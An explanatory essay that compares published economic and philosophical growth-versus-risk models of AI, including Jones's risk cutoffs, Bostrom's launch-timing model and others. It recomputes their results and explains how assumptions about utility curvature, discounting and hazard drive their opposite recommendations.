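# Why published growth-versus-risk models of AI reach opposite recommendations

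## What these models weigh, and the terms they share

A growth-versus-risk model of artificial intelligence (AI) is a formal model that compares the gains from advanced AI with the chance that it causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe. The gains are usually faster economic growth, longer lives, or both. Economists and philosophers have published several such models since 2023. They use much the same arithmetic but reach very different recommendations.

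Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, built one of the best-known models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that became a journal article in 2024. He considered an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. He found that society should reject this AI if the one-time risk of extinction exceeds about 5%, assuming that extra consumption loses its value quickly as people get richer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would raise the life expectancy of people now alive as long as the risk of everyone dying is below 97%. Both numbers are risk cutoffs, meaning the highest one-time risk at which adopting AI is still better than not adopting it. Neither number is a forecast of how dangerous AI is.

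Politicians and companies are now arguing over the same choice. In September 2026 two members of the US Congress unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Two months later the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable but called for legal limits on the speed of development (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

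### The common calculation

Suppose a society has two paths. Without AI, life goes on and has a total value B, for baseline. With AI, a catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ. If the catastrophe does not happen, which has probability 1 − δ, people go on to a life with total value A. Extinction counts as zero, so the expected value of the AI path is the chance of survival times the value of the life that follows. Adopting AI is better when

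(1 − δ) × A > B,

and the risk cutoff is the value of δ that makes the two sides equal:

δ* = 1 − B/A.

The cutoff depends only on the ratio of B to A. If life with AI is worth twice as much as life without it, the cutoff is 50%. Bostrom's 97% comes from comparing a life expectancy of 1,400 years with one of 40, a ratio of 35 to 1. A cutoff of 5% means successful AI would make the future only about 5% better. The two results therefore differ because each author expects a different amount of good from successful AI and measures that good differently.

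### What a year of life is worth

Economists use utility to measure how good an outcome is for a person. In most of their work, the absolute level of utility doesn't matter. A shopper's choices depend on how much utility one more purchase adds, so adding the same constant to every level of utility doesn't change those choices. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) explains that the level does matter when a choice affects survival, because what a person will pay for another year of life depends on the total utility of that year compared with being dead.

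Setting the utility of death at zero gives that comparison a fixed point. The zero is a convention, and any other number would serve if the modeller shifted the utility of being alive by the same amount. It does create a technical problem. Take the standard utility function c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where c is consumption and γ (gamma) is a number that describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 2 and present consumption set to 1, utility comes out at −1. A planner who used this function as it stands would prefer everyone dead. Hall and Jones therefore add a constant, and Jones does the same in his AI models, where he writes it as ū:

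u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

The size of ū determines how much better it is to be alive than dead. Jones derives it from the value of a statistical life, the amount a large group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the group would pay $10 million to save one life, which is roughly the figure US policymakers use. A 40-year-old has perhaps 40 years left, so $10 million per life is $250,000 per year of life. Dividing that by average US consumption, around $40,000 a year, gives 6.25, which Jones rounds to 6.

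This ratio is the value of a year of life, v(c), measured in years of the person's own consumption. Formally, v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. A value of 6 means that a 1% chance of losing a year is as bad as losing 6% of that year's consumption.

The calibration is based on evidence about small risks to individuals, but the models apply it to the death of everyone. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applied the $10 million figure to a 1% risk of death and found that avoiding it would be worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. The method also treats extinction as the sum of many separate deaths, so in Jones's models a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people see these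 as different, and that accounting for the difference could lower the cutoffs.

### Curvature and the ceiling on utility

The number γ is the utility curvature. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ = 1, to a quarter if γ = 2 and to an eighth if γ = 3. Jones chooses ū for each γ so that v(c) is 6 at present consumption. His utility functions therefore all assign the same value to life today and differ only in how much better life becomes as people get richer. The table, calculated from his formulas, compares γ = 1 (logarithmic, or log, utility) with γ = 2.

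| Consumption (today = 1) | Utility of a year, γ = 1 | Utility of a year, γ = 2 | v(c), γ = 1 | v(c), γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.69 | 13 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 | 8.30 | 69 |
| 100 | 10.61 | 6.99 | 10.61 | 699 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7.00 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

With γ = 2, no amount of wealth can lift the utility of a year above 7. Utility with a ceiling like this is called bounded. It occurs whenever γ is above 1, and the ceiling is ū. Someone who already has 6 out of a possible 7 has little to gain from getting richer. Suppose the choice is between today's consumption forever and a gamble that risks extinction for unlimited consumption starting at once. The gamble is worth taking only if the risk is below 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. With log utility there is no ceiling, and the same gamble is worth taking unless extinction is certain.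 Jones finds that implication unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics works with γ above 1.

Curvature can also apply to years of life. In Jones's models, γ applies to consumption within a year, and a second year of the same quality is worth as much as the first, apart from discounting. Bostrom's paper doesn't include consumption, and in its simplest version 1,400 years are worth exactly 35 times as much as 40. A later version applies a γ of 0.26, which Bostrom takes from health economics, to quality-adjusted years of life. Without discounting, that would make 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40. Because Bostrom's 0.26 and a γ of 2 over consumption measure curvature over different things, readers can't tell from the two numbers alone which author is more cautious.

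The right-hand column of the table is the oldest part of this literature. Hall and Jones used it to explain why Americans' spending on health rose from 5.2% of income in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. As people get richer, another year of life adds much more to their well-being than a third car. Jones's *Life and Growth* (a 2013 summary of research published in full in 2016) extended the idea to technologies that can kill. It described a "Russian roulette" economy in which nearly all new ideas raise consumption but a few cause great loss of life. Once people in that economy are rich enough, it can be best to stop research. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) applied the framework to threats to humanity as a whole and drew nearly the opposite lesson. In its model, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety, and richer societies want to spend more on safety.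 Bostrom summarises the argument as saying that faster growth may therefore carry the world through its most dangerous period sooner and improve the odds of long-run survival. The disagreement over whether to slow down or speed up thus predates the AI models, and it arose among people who agreed that life becomes more valuable as incomes rise.

### Discounting

A discount rate reduces the weight of welfare that arrives later. At 1% a year, a good year 40 years from now counts for about two-thirds of a good year today, and at 3% it counts for 30%. Modellers account separately for the chance of dying before that year arrives, although it reduces the weight of future years in the same way. If people face a constant yearly chance of death m and the discount rate is ρ, a life of constant quality is worth 1/(m + ρ) years lived today.

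Discounting greatly reduces the value of very long lives. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a yearly death rate of 2.5%, and one of 1,400 years to about 0.07%. Without discounting, the longer life is worth 35 times the shorter one. At a discount rate of 3%, which Bostrom uses in some later versions of his model, 40 years count as about 18 and 1,400 years as about 33. The longer life is then worth less than twice the shorter one, and the cutoff in the simple launch-or-never choice drops from 97% to about 44%.

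Jones's second model discounts future welfare at 1% a year after allowing for births, which partly offset discounting by adding people to the future. With a 1% death rate, a constant stream of welfare is worth 50 times one year of welfare today. Halving the death rate would raise that to 67 times. The curvature of utility over consumption does not shrink this gain, because the gain comes from more years of life rather than more spending in each year.

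### Annual hazard and one-time risk

Some models use a one-time risk, which is the probability of catastrophe at a single dangerous moment, such as the launch of a superintelligence. Others use an annual hazard, which is the probability of catastrophe in each year, given survival so far. Jones uses an annual hazard in his first model and a one-time risk in his second, so readers need to be able to convert between them.

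If the annual hazard is h, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−hT), and the total risk is one minus that. A hazard of 1% a year for 40 years gives a total risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. The total is less than 40% because a catastrophe in year 30 can happen only if there was none in the first 29. At 2% a year, the total over 40 years is about 55%. A one-time risk of 5% equals a hazard of 1% a year for about five years, or of about 0.13% a year for 40.

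Two situations with the same total risk can still call for different decisions. A society that faces a hazard of 1% a year can stop after ten years, having taken less than a third of the 33% total risk, but a society that takes the whole risk in a single launch can't reverse part of it. Timing also matters because people who die in year 30 have had 30 years of life with AI. Jones's first model removes this difference in timing by assuming that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. In that model, the number of years represents how intensively society uses the technology.

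### Four groups of assumptions

Everything that goes into these models falls into one of four groups.

Utility assumptions determine the value of an outcome. They include γ, the constant ū (and with it v(c)), the assignment of zero utility to death, and the discount rate. They also determine whose welfare counts. Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist regardless of what is chosen. An impersonal view also counts possible future people.

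Growth assumptions describe what AI delivers if it goes well. Longer and better lives belong here along with faster growth in consumption.

Hazard assumptions specify how large the risk is, whether it is annual or one-time, and whether safety work reduces it. There is little evidence for these assumptions. Jones calls his own annual figures of 1% and 2% "completely made up". Amodei objects to using a fixed probability, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it.

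The baseline is how fast the economy grows, how many people die, and which other catastrophes threaten if AI is adopted later or not at all. It is easy to overlook but can matter a great deal. The 14% cutoff for unlimited wealth assumed that consumption would stay constant without AI. In Jones's second model, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI, which covers part of the distance to the ceiling, so the cutoff falls to 7%.

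| Group | Jones, second model | Bostrom, simplest model |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | γ of about 1, 2 or 3 over consumption; v(c) = 6; discounting at 1% a year after births | Every year of life counts equally; no discounting |
| Growth | Consumption grows 10% a year or becomes unlimited at once; death rate stays at 1% a year or halves | Life expectancy rises to 1,400 years |
| Hazard | One-time risk at adoption | One-time risk at launch |
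| Baseline | Consumption grows 2% a year; death rate of 1% a year | 40 more years of life |

An assumption is decisive if changing it to another published value, with everything else held fixed, reverses the model's recommendation. Even a large change in the cutoff may not reverse it. The 3% discount rate lowers the cutoff in Bostrom's simplest model from 97% to 44%. The rate is therefore decisive for someone who puts the risk of a launch at 60%, but someone who puts it at 20% would launch either way.

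## First establish what each model is choosing between

Two models contradict each other only if they cover the same choice. Some growth-versus-risk models compare using AI with never using it. Others are used to find the best launch date, the best growth rate for technology in general, or the best amount to spend on safety.

Jones's own papers can seem to conflict for this reason. In 2024 he asked whether society should adopt a dangerous AI at all. In 2025 he assumed that someone will develop it and asked how much to spend on reducing the danger. If the one-time risk is 1% and γ over consumption is 2, the cutoff in Jones's 2024 model is 4.9%, so society should adopt the AI. At the same 1% risk, the central assumptions of his 2025 model imply that society should spend 15.8% of GDP each year on safety for a decade. A society could follow both recommendations, although the first, quoted alone,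 could suggest that a 1% risk is acceptable and the second that it is alarming.

### The options in each model

Jones's 2024 paper contains two models. In the first, society chooses how many years to use AI. In the second, it either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) also compares going ahead with not going ahead, in this case with transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. On the safe path, people either don't develop it or keep control of it, and the economy grows by 1.75% a year with no existential risk. Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much society would pay to remove the risk.

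Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, but most of his paper is about when to launch. His fuller models separate the years before the AI exists from any pause between its completion and its release. Tom Houlden, in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024), adds a pause to Jones's first model and lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI.

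In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), a revision of Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how fast technology as a whole should advance. They object that much of the literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe, although dangerous technologies already exist. Their 2024 version concerned a "sector-neutral" acceleration, one that speeds up all technologies alike. An argument for that kind of acceleration doesn't settle whether to delay one particular AI system, so a person can consistently want faster technological progress overall and a later launch of superintelligence.

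Other economists study how to regulate a technology whose dangers are still unknown. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), show that delay can be best if the harm is hard to reverse. Koh and Sanguanmoo, in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), classify that paper as a model of learning by waiting, where information arrives as time passes, and work by Joshua Gans (2025) as learning by doing, where information comes from using the technology. Their own model includes both. They ask how a regulator should constrain a firm that doesn't bear all the harm it might cause, so their answer is a rule for the firm rather than an acceptable level of risk.

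| Model | Choice | Alternative | Whose welfare counts | Form of the risk | Recommendation and caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones 2024, first model | Years of AI use | Fewer years or none; no growth without AI | A constant population | Annual hazard, with all the danger arriving at once | Depends heavily on γ and the hazard; Jones intends no exact answer |
| Jones 2024, second model | Adopt or never adopt | 2% growth and a 1% death rate | Present and future people, with discounting | One-time risk | Adopt if the risk is below the cutoff; delay may be better if it lowers the risk |
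| Jones 2025 | Share of GDP for safety | More consumption | Present people only, in the main version | One-time risk after about ten years; spending lowers it | At least 1% of GDP a year in most cases; nothing if the risk is low and spending has little effect |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025 | Growth rate of technology | Slower growth or stagnation | Society, through consumption and survival | State risk, with transition risk as a separate case | The safest growth rate is typically above zero and may be high |
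| Bostrom 2026 | Launch date and length of pause | Another date, or never | People alive now | One-time risk at launch; safety work lowers it | Develop the AI quickly, then perhaps pause briefly; no particular policy follows |
| Acemoglu and Lensman 2024 | Speed of adoption | Faster or slower adoption | Society | Unknown harm, hard to reverse; time reveals it | Delay can be best |
| Gans 2025 | Speed of adoption | Faster or slower adoption | Society | Unknown harm; use reveals it | Waiting alone brings no information |
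| Koh and Sanguanmoo 2026 | Rule for how fast a firm may scale up | Taxes or other limits | Society, not the firm | Unknown harm from irreversible scaling; time and use both reveal it | A speed limit that changes with the evidence; the main model leaves out safety work |
| Growiec and Prettner 2026 | Develop transformative AI or not; payment for safety | 1.75% growth with no existential risk | Humanity, with discounting | Extinction at some date, or an annual hazard that rises with consumption | Spend heavily on safety; perhaps don't develop the AI if some risk remains; treat the results with "due caution" |
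| Houlden 2024 | Length of pause and years of use | Immediate use; 2% growth without AI | A constant population, with discounting | Annual hazard during use; a pause lowers it | Pause only if the risk falls quickly and either γ or the discount rate is low; he later corrected these results and warns against taking them literally |

### Which models can recommend a pause

A pause can be the best policy in a model only if waiting is an option and something improves during the wait. Bostrom's launch-date model and Houlden's extension meet both conditions because the risk falls over time. Acemoglu and Lensman's model meets them because information arrives over time. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator can hold the technology at its current scale while evidence arrives. They also describe an extension in which the delay gives society time to reduce the harm. In a version of Bostrom's model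 with safety tests, the best policy is to launch soon if the results are good and wait if they are bad.

Both of Jones's 2024 models, his 2025 model, Growiec and Prettner's comparison and Bostrom's launch-or-never calculation leave out the option to wait. Their results therefore are not evidence against a pause, and they don't show that permanent abandonment is the best form of caution. Even if Growiec and Prettner find that not developing the AI is better than going ahead, a 20-year delay might be better than either.

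In Jones's second model with γ = 2, simply letting society adopt the AI in any later year would not make waiting the best choice. Society should still adopt now or never. The one-time risk is the same whenever it adopts, but ordinary growth keeps making people richer, which leaves less for AI to add. So if adoption isn't worth the risk today, it won't be worth it in 30 years either. If it is worth the risk today, the gains lost by waiting outweigh the benefit of postponing the danger.

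In the models by Gans and by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, waiting is possible but may bring no benefit. If people learn about harm only by using AI, they learn nothing from a year without it. If existing technologies are already dangerous, a complete halt leaves society exposed to them for longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's framework can still support slowing down when technology is advancing faster than the safest rate.

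It also matters whether the length of the pause is fixed or chosen. Houlden found that a compulsory six-month pause reduced welfare in most of his cases. When he let society choose the length, the option to pause could never reduce welfare, because society could choose zero. His result for the six-month pause is therefore not evidence against every pause.

### Why a risk cutoff is not a recommendation

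A risk cutoff is only a break-even point, so the gain from adopting AI is very small just below it. In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an expected 40 years of life left without a launch. Launching AI raises that to 56 years if the risk of killing everyone is 96%, and to 1,260 years if the risk is 10%.

Suppose that waiting one year would lower the risk from 96% to 95%. With Bostrom's death rates, waiting would raise life expectancy from 56 years to about 69, even after allowing for the people who die during that year. Launching at 96% risk is therefore better than never launching, but much worse than a short delay. If the risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula for the best launch date favours an immediate launch only when the risk is below about 19%. The 97% cutoff and the 19% threshold rest on the same assumptions about length of life, but the 97% cutoff is for choosing between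 launching now and never launching, and the 19% threshold is for choosing between launching now and launching later.

Jones's first model has a similar gap. With log utility and an annual hazard of 1%, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years, at a total risk of 33%. Using it for 94 years, at a total risk of 61%, would still leave society slightly better off than never using it. The break-even risk is therefore nearly twice the optimal risk.

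Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI while safety work can still lower the risk, and that calculations like his apply once safety work can no longer do so. On that reading, his cutoffs apply to the risk that remains after society has taken the worthwhile precautions. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy. Nobody fully controls the launch date, and a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects.

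A cutoff for the average person also hides disagreement among people. Bostrom points out that old and sick people have more reason to want an early launch than young and healthy people, who can wait longer. Jones similarly points out that poorer people gain more from extra consumption and would accept larger risks to get it.

### How to audit a model

An audit of one of these models has four steps:

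1. Reproduce a number that the author published.
2. Change one assumption to a value from another paper and keep everything else fixed.
3. Record whether the recommendation reverses.
4. Repeat the test with pairs of changes.

The first step checks that the auditor has understood the formula, and it can also expose mistakes. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind his table of optimal pauses. The program had stopped at a choice that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, some pauses are worthwhile after all.

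Using values from other papers stops the auditor from inventing a number to get the desired answer. It doesn't make those values correct, so the auditor still needs to check the evidence for them separately.

Changing two assumptions together can reverse a recommendation that would survive either change alone. Bostrom's simplest model favors launching AI if the risk is below 97%. That cutoff falls to 50% if successful AI only doubles life expectancy, as in some of Jones's cases, and to 44% with a 3% discount rate alone. With both changes, it falls to 23%. Someone who puts the risk at 30% would therefore launch after either change, but not after both.

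The auditor should also record the range of risks for which the recommendation reverses, such as 50% to 97% when AI only doubles life expectancy. Models without a cutoff need a different test:

- In a launch-date model, the recommendation reverses when the best choice changes between launching now, waiting and never launching.
- In a spending model, it reverses when the best amount changes between zero and something above zero.
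- In a growth model, it reverses when faster growth changes from lowering the total risk to raising it.

### Errors the audit should catch

The same symbol can mean different things in different models. In Jones's first model, a δ of 5% is an annual hazard, which compounds to a 39% risk over ten years, but in his second model it is a one-time risk. Growiec and Prettner use δ for the rate at which machines and buildings wear out. They write the extinction hazard as m, which Jones and Bostrom use for ordinary deaths.

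Even two total risks may not be comparable. In Jones's first model, with log utility, the best amount of risk to take is 33%. In his second, with γ very close to 1, the most risk worth taking is 35%. The most worth taking in the first model is 61%.

Bostrom's curvature parameter γ applies to years of life, so an auditor can't put it into Jones's formula, where γ applies to consumption. Even two values of γ for consumption may need converting. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, while Jones chooses the constant in his utility function to match the value of a year of life. With γ = 2, their utility functions imply the same choices only if people today consume seven times that minimum.

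Houlden notes that a 1% annual chance of extinction from causes other than AI has the same effect in the formula as discounting the future by 1% a year. If an author has already raised the discount rate to allow for such dangers, an auditor who adds them as a separate hazard counts them twice and makes the future look too short.

Finally, the auditor should check which version of a paper a number comes from. In the 2025 version of their paper, Growiec and Prettner describe a choice made by a representative individual, but in the 2026 version they describe a choice made by a planner acting for humanity.

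## Recompute Jones's two models of 2024

Jones's first model calculates how long society should run an AI that brings both fast growth and a yearly chance of extinction. The second calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking to adopt such an AI permanently. The figures below use the settings of the November 2023 working paper. In both models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption to the average American.

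### How long to run the AI

Suppose society runs the AI for T years. If people survive, consumption per person grows from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), where g is the growth rate. The chance of surviving is e^(−δT), where δ is the annual hazard. All the growth and danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever. With N people and a discount rate of ρ, expected welfare is

W(T) = e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)) × N/ρ.

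One more year of AI has a benefit and a cost. It raises consumption by a proportion g, which adds g × c × u′(c) to each person's yearly utility. It also carries a probability δ of losing all that utility, an expected loss of δ × u(c). Society should continue until the two are equal:

δ × u(c*) = g × c* × u′(c*).

Dividing both sides by δ × c* × u′(c*) turns the left side into the value of a year of life:

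v(c*) = g/δ.

This rule includes neither the population nor the discount rate, as noted in the lecture summary from Markus' Academy (2023), an online seminar series at Princeton. A larger population multiplies the gains and losses equally. Discounting has no effect because everything in the model happens at the same time.

The average American values a year of life at 6 years of consumption, so an annual hazard of 1% is equivalent to losing 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. A year of AI adds 10%, so it is worth starting. As people get richer, they value a year of life more, and they should stop using AI when that value reaches 10 years of consumption, because the loss then equals the 10% gain.

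How soon that happens depends on γ, the curvature of utility over consumption. With log utility (γ = 1) and present consumption set to 1, v(c) = 6 + log c. This reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after only 4.5 years, when consumption is 11/7 of its present level. With γ = 3, v(c) = 6.5c² − 0.5, and the wait is shorter still.

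| γ over consumption | Final consumption (today = 1), δ = 1% | Years of use, δ = 1% | Total extinction risk, δ = 1% | Years of use, δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40.0 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

These results match Jones's table. For comparison, US income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. With log utility, society would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a rise three times as large.

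At a hazard of 2%, the risk from the first year of AI is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, and growth adds only 10%, so society should never start. γ doesn't affect this decision, because v(c) is 6 today for every γ. The decision depends only on whether g/δ is above 6, which with 10% growth requires a hazard below about 1.67% a year.

Jones stresses how sensitive the log result is to the hazard, since doubling it from 1% to 2% cuts the best run from 40 years to none. But the best run shortens gradually between those values. With log utility and 10% growth, the rule simplifies to T* = 1/δ − 60, so the best run is 20 years at a hazard of 1.25%, under 7 years at 1.5%, and zero at 1.67%. A small error in the hazard therefore changes a long run by years if the hazard is near 1%, and changes the length of an already short run if it is near 1.67%.

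The curvature of utility matters most when the hazard is low. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, a society with log utility would run the AI for 940 years and accept a total risk of 61%. With γ = 2, it would stop after 27 years, at a total risk of under 3%. As the hazard approaches zero, the total risk under log utility approaches 1 − 1/e, or 63%, whereas with γ = 2 the optimal total risk is at most 5.4% at any hazard. The log result is hard to take literally at such low hazards, because consumption would grow by a factor of more than 10⁴⁰ over the 940 years.

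The model also assumes no growth without AI, which makes AI look better. When Houlden allowed ordinary growth of 2% a year, the optimal time to run AI at a 1% hazard fell from 37 years to 15, with γ = 1.01 (close to log utility).

### Why poorer people accept more risk

People with different incomes have different values of v(c), so they disagree about whether to start. A poor person gains more from extra consumption and loses less consumption by dying, so they have a lower v(c) and would accept a higher hazard.

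The table applies the rule δ < g/v(c) to people at three levels of consumption, with 10% growth.

| Consumption per year | Highest hazard, γ = 1 | Highest hazard, γ = 2 | Highest hazard, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| $40,000 (US average) | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $80,000 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

γ does not affect whether the average American would start the AI, but it has a large effect for everyone else. At a hazard of 2% and γ = 2, the average American would never start the AI, while someone who consumes half as much would run it for about five years and accept a 10% risk of extinction.

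The calculation fails for the very poor. With γ = 2, the value of a year of life falls to zero at one-seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Below that level, the utility function implies that life is worse than death. With γ = 3, the threshold is about $11,000. Jones mentions a related limit, that v(c) arguably should not fall below 1, because anyone would give up a year's consumption to have the year of life. The model supports the claim that poorer people have more reason to gamble on growth, but with γ of 2 or 3 it can't measure how much risk people in the poorest countries would accept.

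Differences in γ matter too. In an interview for *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, 2024), Jones said that entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. For an entrepreneur with log utility who consumes twice the US average and faces a 1% hazard, the best choice is to run the AI for 33 years, with a 28% risk of extinction. That choice would leave an average American with γ = 2 worse off than if nobody had used the AI, reducing their expected yearly utility from 6 to about 5. A run of 4.5 years would raise it slightly.

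### Whether to adopt AI permanently

In the second model, where the choice is permanent, consumption grows over time, people die at a constant yearly rate m, and births occur at a constant rate b per living person.

Total welfare adds up the utility of everyone alive in each year, discounted at the rate ρ. With present consumption set to 1 and γ above 1, it is

U(g, m) = N₀ × [ū/(ρ − b + m) − (1/(γ − 1))/(ρ − b + m + (γ − 1)g)].

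The first term is the welfare people would have if they were at the utility ceiling, ū, from the first day. The second subtracts the shortfall while they are below it. Faster growth shrinks the shortfall but leaves the first term unchanged. A lower death rate raises the first term.

The cutoff is again one minus the ratio of welfare without AI, marked 0, to welfare after successful adoption:

δ* = 1 − U(g₀, m₀)/U(g_AI, m_AI).

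Jones sets ρ − b at 1%. Without AI, 1% of people die each year, so the effective discount rate, ρ − b + m, is 2%. Consumption grows by 2% a year. With γ = 2, the ceiling is 7, and welfare per person without AI is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. The next table gives the full calculation for every other case. Its fourth row, with longer lives but no extra growth, is an additional calculation from the same formula.

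| Future with γ = 2 | Welfare at the ceiling | Shortfall | Total | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 350.0 | 25.0 | 325.0 | n/a |
| 10% growth | 350.0 | 8.3 | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 350.0 | 0 | 350.0 | 7.1% |
| Halved death rate, 2% growth | 466.7 | 28.6 | 438.1 | 25.8% |
| Halved death rate, 10% growth | 466.7 | 8.7 | 458.0 | 29.0% |
| Halved death rate, infinite consumption | 466.7 | 0 | 466.7 | 30.4% |

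Without AI, ordinary growth already gives people 325 of a possible 350, so even infinite consumption from the first day can add only 25. Growth of 10% a year adds two-thirds of that. Replacing very fast growth with infinite wealth therefore raises the cutoff by only about two percentage points.

Repeating the calculation for the other values of γ gives these cutoffs:

| γ over consumption | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | Halved death rate, 2% growth | Halved death rate, 10% growth |
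|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 28.3% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 25.4% | 26.5% |

The third column of cutoffs is an additional calculation, and the other columns match Jones's results. He uses γ = 1.01 instead of exact log utility because the formula requires γ above 1.

If AI brings only growth, the highest one-time risk worth accepting falls from 35% with near-log utility to 4.9% with γ = 2, Jones's middle case. Someone who puts the risk between those figures would adopt the AI with near-log utility and reject it with γ = 2. Much of the fall occurs soon after γ rises above 1, and the cutoff is already about 10% at γ = 1.5.

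Jones's slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), put the cutoff at "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3, but the working paper's settings produce a figure that low only for γ = 3. The slides don't list their discount rates. With γ = 2, the formula above gives 2% if the effective discount rate falls from 2% to about 0.45%. A quotation of the slides' or the working paper's cutoff should therefore include its γ and discount rate.

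### How much longer life contributes

Halving the death rate raises the cutoff for γ = 2 from 4.9% to 29%. Most of the increase comes from longer life. With the death rate halved and growth left at 2%, the cutoff is 25.8%, and raising growth to 10% adds only about three points. Successful AI raises total welfare from 325 to 458, a gain of 133. Longer life alone accounts for 113 of that, faster growth alone for 17, and the combination of the two for the remaining 3.

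The order is different with near-log utility, where 10% growth alone gives a cutoff of 35% and a halved death rate alone gives 28%. The second cutoff barely changes as γ rises, because γ applies only to consumption.

Even a much smaller gain in life expectancy would matter. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, lowering the death rate from 1% to 0.89% would increase life expectancy from 100 years to 112 and raise the cutoff for acceptable risk from 4.9% to about 10%. Those twelve years would raise the cutoff about as much as the increase in growth from 2% to 10%.

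Jones's starting death rate is also inconsistent with his value for a year of life. A constant death rate of 1% gives people an expected 100 more years of life at any age, but Jones obtained the value of 6 by assuming that a 40-year-old has 40 years left. A death rate of 2.5% would match that assumption. If AI halved that rate and raised growth to 10%, the cutoff with γ = 2 would be 40% instead of 29%. If AI raised growth but left the death rate at 2.5%, the cutoff would be 5.6%. Jones's results for longer life are therefore more cautious than his own calibration suggests.

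Jones explains the large effect by noting that deaths from illness and deaths from AI are "in the same units". Markus' Academy describes the choice as trading "lives vs lives" rather than lives for consumption. A person who would otherwise die of cancer may reasonably accept some danger from an AI that cures it. If AI adds a 0.5% annual risk of death but cuts the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5%, a person's yearly chance of dying stays at 1%.

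For humanity, those two futures are very different. At a hazard of 0.5% a year, the chance of avoiding extinction for 500 years is about 8%. In Jones's second model, births depend on the number of people alive, so the lower death rate would make the surviving population about 12 times as large as it would otherwise be. The expected number of people alive is therefore the same on both paths, even though humanity is certain to survive on one and has a 92% chance of extinction on the other. Treating the paths as equal requires accepting that a larger population in a few possible futures makes up for extinction in the rest.

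Houlden derives a similar result for the first model. If the population grows at rate n while the AI runs, the rule becomes v(c*) = g/(δ − n), because population growth directly offsets the hazard. If n is at least as large as δ, there is never a reason to stop, even though running the AI long enough makes extinction almost certain.

### What happens when the future counts for more

Discounting less has opposite effects in the second model, depending on whether AI lengthens life. Jones shows this by lowering ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%. A negative value means that births add people to the future faster than discounting reduces their weight. He also assumes infinite consumption and, in one version, a halved death rate.

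Start with AI that brings infinite consumption but no longer lives. The formula then reduces to

δ* = [1/(1 + (γ − 1)v(c₀))] × [1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/(ρ − b + m))].

With γ = 2, the first factor is 1/7. Under the original settings, the second is 1/2, so the cutoff is 7.1%. When the effective discount rate falls from 2% to 0.55%, the second factor falls to about 0.22 and the cutoff to 3.1%. At the lower rate, most of the value lies in a distant future in which ordinary growth would have made people rich even without AI. AI mainly improves the early decades, but extinction would also destroy everything after them. The cutoff approaches zero as the effective rate does.

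If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to about 91%. The effective discount rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so the same yearly utility is worth 11 times as much with AI. Even with no income gains, society would accept any risk below 1 − 1/11, or 91%.

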